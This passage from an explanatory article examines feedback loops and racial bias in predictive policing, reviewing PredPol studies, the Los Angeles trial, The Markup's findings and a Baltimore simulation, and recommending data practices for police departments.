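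The filter also works only if officers find the same share of crimes in each area on every visit. If two areas had equal crime but officers searched twice as many people in one and found twice as many offences, the filter would give that area two-thirds of the patrols. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solutions might fail if recorded crime doesn't match true crime. Their model leaves out any effect of patrols on crime or on residents' willingness to report it.

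### Can the forecast withstand recording errors?

PredPol's co-founder Brantingham has tested how much errors in the records change the company's type of model. In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*, he argues that officers' prejudice can skew forecasts in two directions. Officers may play down crimes against victims from a group they are prejudiced against, which lowers the forecast for those victims' neighbourhood, or exaggerate offences by suspects from that group, which raises the forecast. Because police learn of most crimes from the public, he expects the first effect to be more common and to lead to too little policing.

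He simulated 620 crimes at a single location, removed between 2% and 20% of them at random, and refitted the model, repeating this five times at each level. The estimates mostly stayed within the normal variation between simulations with complete records, and he concluded that misrecording would be hard to detect unless it affected perhaps 20% of crimes or more. When he added crimes instead, the threshold was about 5%.

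An error that is hard to detect can still affect patrols. Chance raises a location's forecast in some months and lowers it in others, while biased recording can lower it every month. Brantingham's simulation settings produce an average of 1.25 crimes a day. If 20% of those crimes are missing from the records, the recorded average falls to one a day, and the location would rank below another that has 1.1 crimes a day and records them all. Brantingham acknowledges that a small error can move a location across the cutoff for patrols.

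He also acknowledges that removing crimes at random is unrealistic, and that the results might differ if misrecording affected clusters of crimes. He did not simulate patrols creating new records, so the test can't show how errors would grow through feedback. He set aside crimes that victims never report, which leave a much bigger gap than 20% in United States crime records.

### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

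The best field evidence from PredPol's developers is *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which used a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers in a division received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol during free time on shift. The map came from either PredPol's algorithm or a police analyst, chosen at random, and officers didn't know which.

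The maps covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. With an average amount of patrol, crime fell by 7.4% on days with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% on days with the analysts' maps. The estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm's maps prevented more crime than the analysts' maps.

Across the three divisions, the racial make-up of arrests was almost the same for both types of map:

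| Group | Share of arrests, analysts' maps | Share of arrests, algorithm's maps |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 41% | 41% |
| Latino | 45% | 46% |
| White | 14% | 13% |

Adjusted for the number of days, arrests inside the boxes were about twice as high with the algorithm's maps (326) as with the analysts' (169). Brantingham and colleagues attribute the difference to the algorithm choosing places with more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were similar with both sets of maps in two divisions and lower with the algorithm's in the third.

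That explanation is plausible, but dividing by recorded crime can hide some of the feedback. If officers record more crimes because they are in a box, arrests and recorded crimes may both rise while the number of arrests per crime stays level. The racial comparison inside the boxes also uses few arrests. The Black share of these arrests rose from 70% to 76% in the Southwest division, but there was no statistically significant change across the three divisions.

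The trial compared the algorithm with analysts, so it can't show whether either was fair. Brantingham and colleagues say they didn't measure stops or searches that ended without an arrest, or test whether the arrests themselves were biased. They also limit their conclusion to the trial's three offences, and say there may be reason to be pessimistic about forecasts that use arrests or offences that officers have discretion over.

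The design also makes long-term feedback hard to detect. The two types of map alternated in the same divisions, so records from one day's patrols could influence later maps of both types. To measure a growing skew, researchers would need to use each method in separate areas for months or years.

Data from ordinary use are less controlled but cover more places. The Markup (2021) compared predictions with arrests in 11 departments and found that arrest rates in predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime there that day. This is evidence against a strong immediate effect on arrests, but officers may have ignored many of the predictions. Areas with many predictions also tended to have high arrest rates overall, which could reflect earlier policing, more crime or both.

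### 300 days in Baltimore

A department that gives up forecasting software may go back to ordinary hotspot maps, which can have the same problem. In their simulation of Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues compared PredPol's type of model with two hotspot maps, one based on the past month of crime and the other on about a year. Both maps were made by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth hump over each past crime and adds the humps together, so the map is highest where crimes cluster.

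The simulation started on 1 January 2019 and ran for 300 days. Each morning, it assigned officers to neighbourhoods. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, two had a 75% chance, and three had an 87.5% chance. The simulation then added the detected crimes to the data used for the next day's assignments.

Semsar and colleagues ran eight settings 20 times each. The settings combined 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and data with or without residents' reports.

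On average over the 300 days, the forecast detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest racial gap in six settings on the measure that compares each neighbourhood's share of officers with its share of crime, and in five on the measure that compares shares of officers alone. So on these measures, replacing the forecast with a hotspot map would usually have made patrols less accurate and less fair.

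But the forecast got worse over time in more of the settings. The table shows the number of settings, out of eight, in which each measure got worse.

| Measure | Forecast | One-year map | One-month map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenness between neighbourhoods | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Racial gap in officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Racial gap in officers relative to crime | 6 | 6 | 4 |

By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate in six settings. A single day's result is noisy, but a city that judged the methods from a short pilot could choose one that does worse later. In further tests with other reporting rates, unevenness between neighbourhoods grew clearly faster under the forecast than under the one-year map, but about as fast as under the one-month map. Keeping a longer history may therefore slow the feedback, as it does in the urn model.

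The direction of the racial skew depended on the crimes used. With aggravated assaults, the forecast moved patrols towards Black neighbourhoods over time in most settings. With all crimes, it moved them towards white ones, and the neighbourhoods it most often over-policed included Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mostly white. A neighbourhood was over-policed if its share of officers exceeded its share of crime. Some racial gaps narrowed only because patrols had started in neighbourhoods of one race and were moving towards those of another, so a longer simulation might have shown those gaps reopening in the other direction.

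In the settings with residents' reports, Semsar and colleagues used a 40% reporting rate in every neighbourhood, and also tried 20% and 60% everywhere. The reports therefore reflected where crime occurred, and the study didn't test unequal reporting, which moved hotspots to the wrong districts in the Bogotá simulation. The study also assumed that patrols prevented no crimes. None of the three methods included a correction, so the results show how feedback develops but not how well a correction would stop it.

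### What to repeat and what to leave out

Departments should exclude drug arrests, traffic stops and other officer-initiated records from the data they use to direct patrols. The urn filter could correct these records only if officers looked equally hard everywhere, and the Oakland arrests suggest that they don't. Departments should still keep the records, because they help outsiders check where police make stops and arrests.

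For burglaries, assaults and other crimes with victims, a department should sort records by whether a resident or an officer first reported the incident. Many departments could do this already, if their dispatch data separate the two as Chandler's do. The simplest choice is to forecast from residents' calls alone. If a department also wants to use crimes that officers found, it has to weight them by patrol time each time it retrains the model.

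Those weights should be based on where officers actually went, since officers may ignore the forecast. Officers in the Los Angeles trial logged when they entered and left each box, so collecting the data is possible. But of the 38 agencies The Markup studied, only one supplied more than a few days of such records, and those records were sparse.

Analysts also have to correct each new batch of residents' calls for unequal reporting, or the old skew will return as new data replace the corrected records. Patrols may change how readily people call, so analysts need to update the reporting rates from time to time, though they don't need a new survey every month. Suppose reporting in district B rises from 40% to 50%, so residents report 250 of its 500 incidents. An analyst who still divides by 0.4 will estimate 625 incidents and give B 5.6 of the ten units instead of five.

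A fairness rule has to apply each time the department assigns patrols, but it doesn't correct the records. In the FASE simulation, the detection gap persisted despite patrol parity.

A department could also send some patrols to randomly chosen places, so that officers visit areas the forecast ranks low. If it spread 5% of 1,000 monthly visits over 50 areas, each area would get one extra visit a month. If each visit had a 10% chance of finding a crime, officers would find about one crime per area every ten months, so the department would still have to rely on residents' reports for most of its evidence about places that police rarely patrol.
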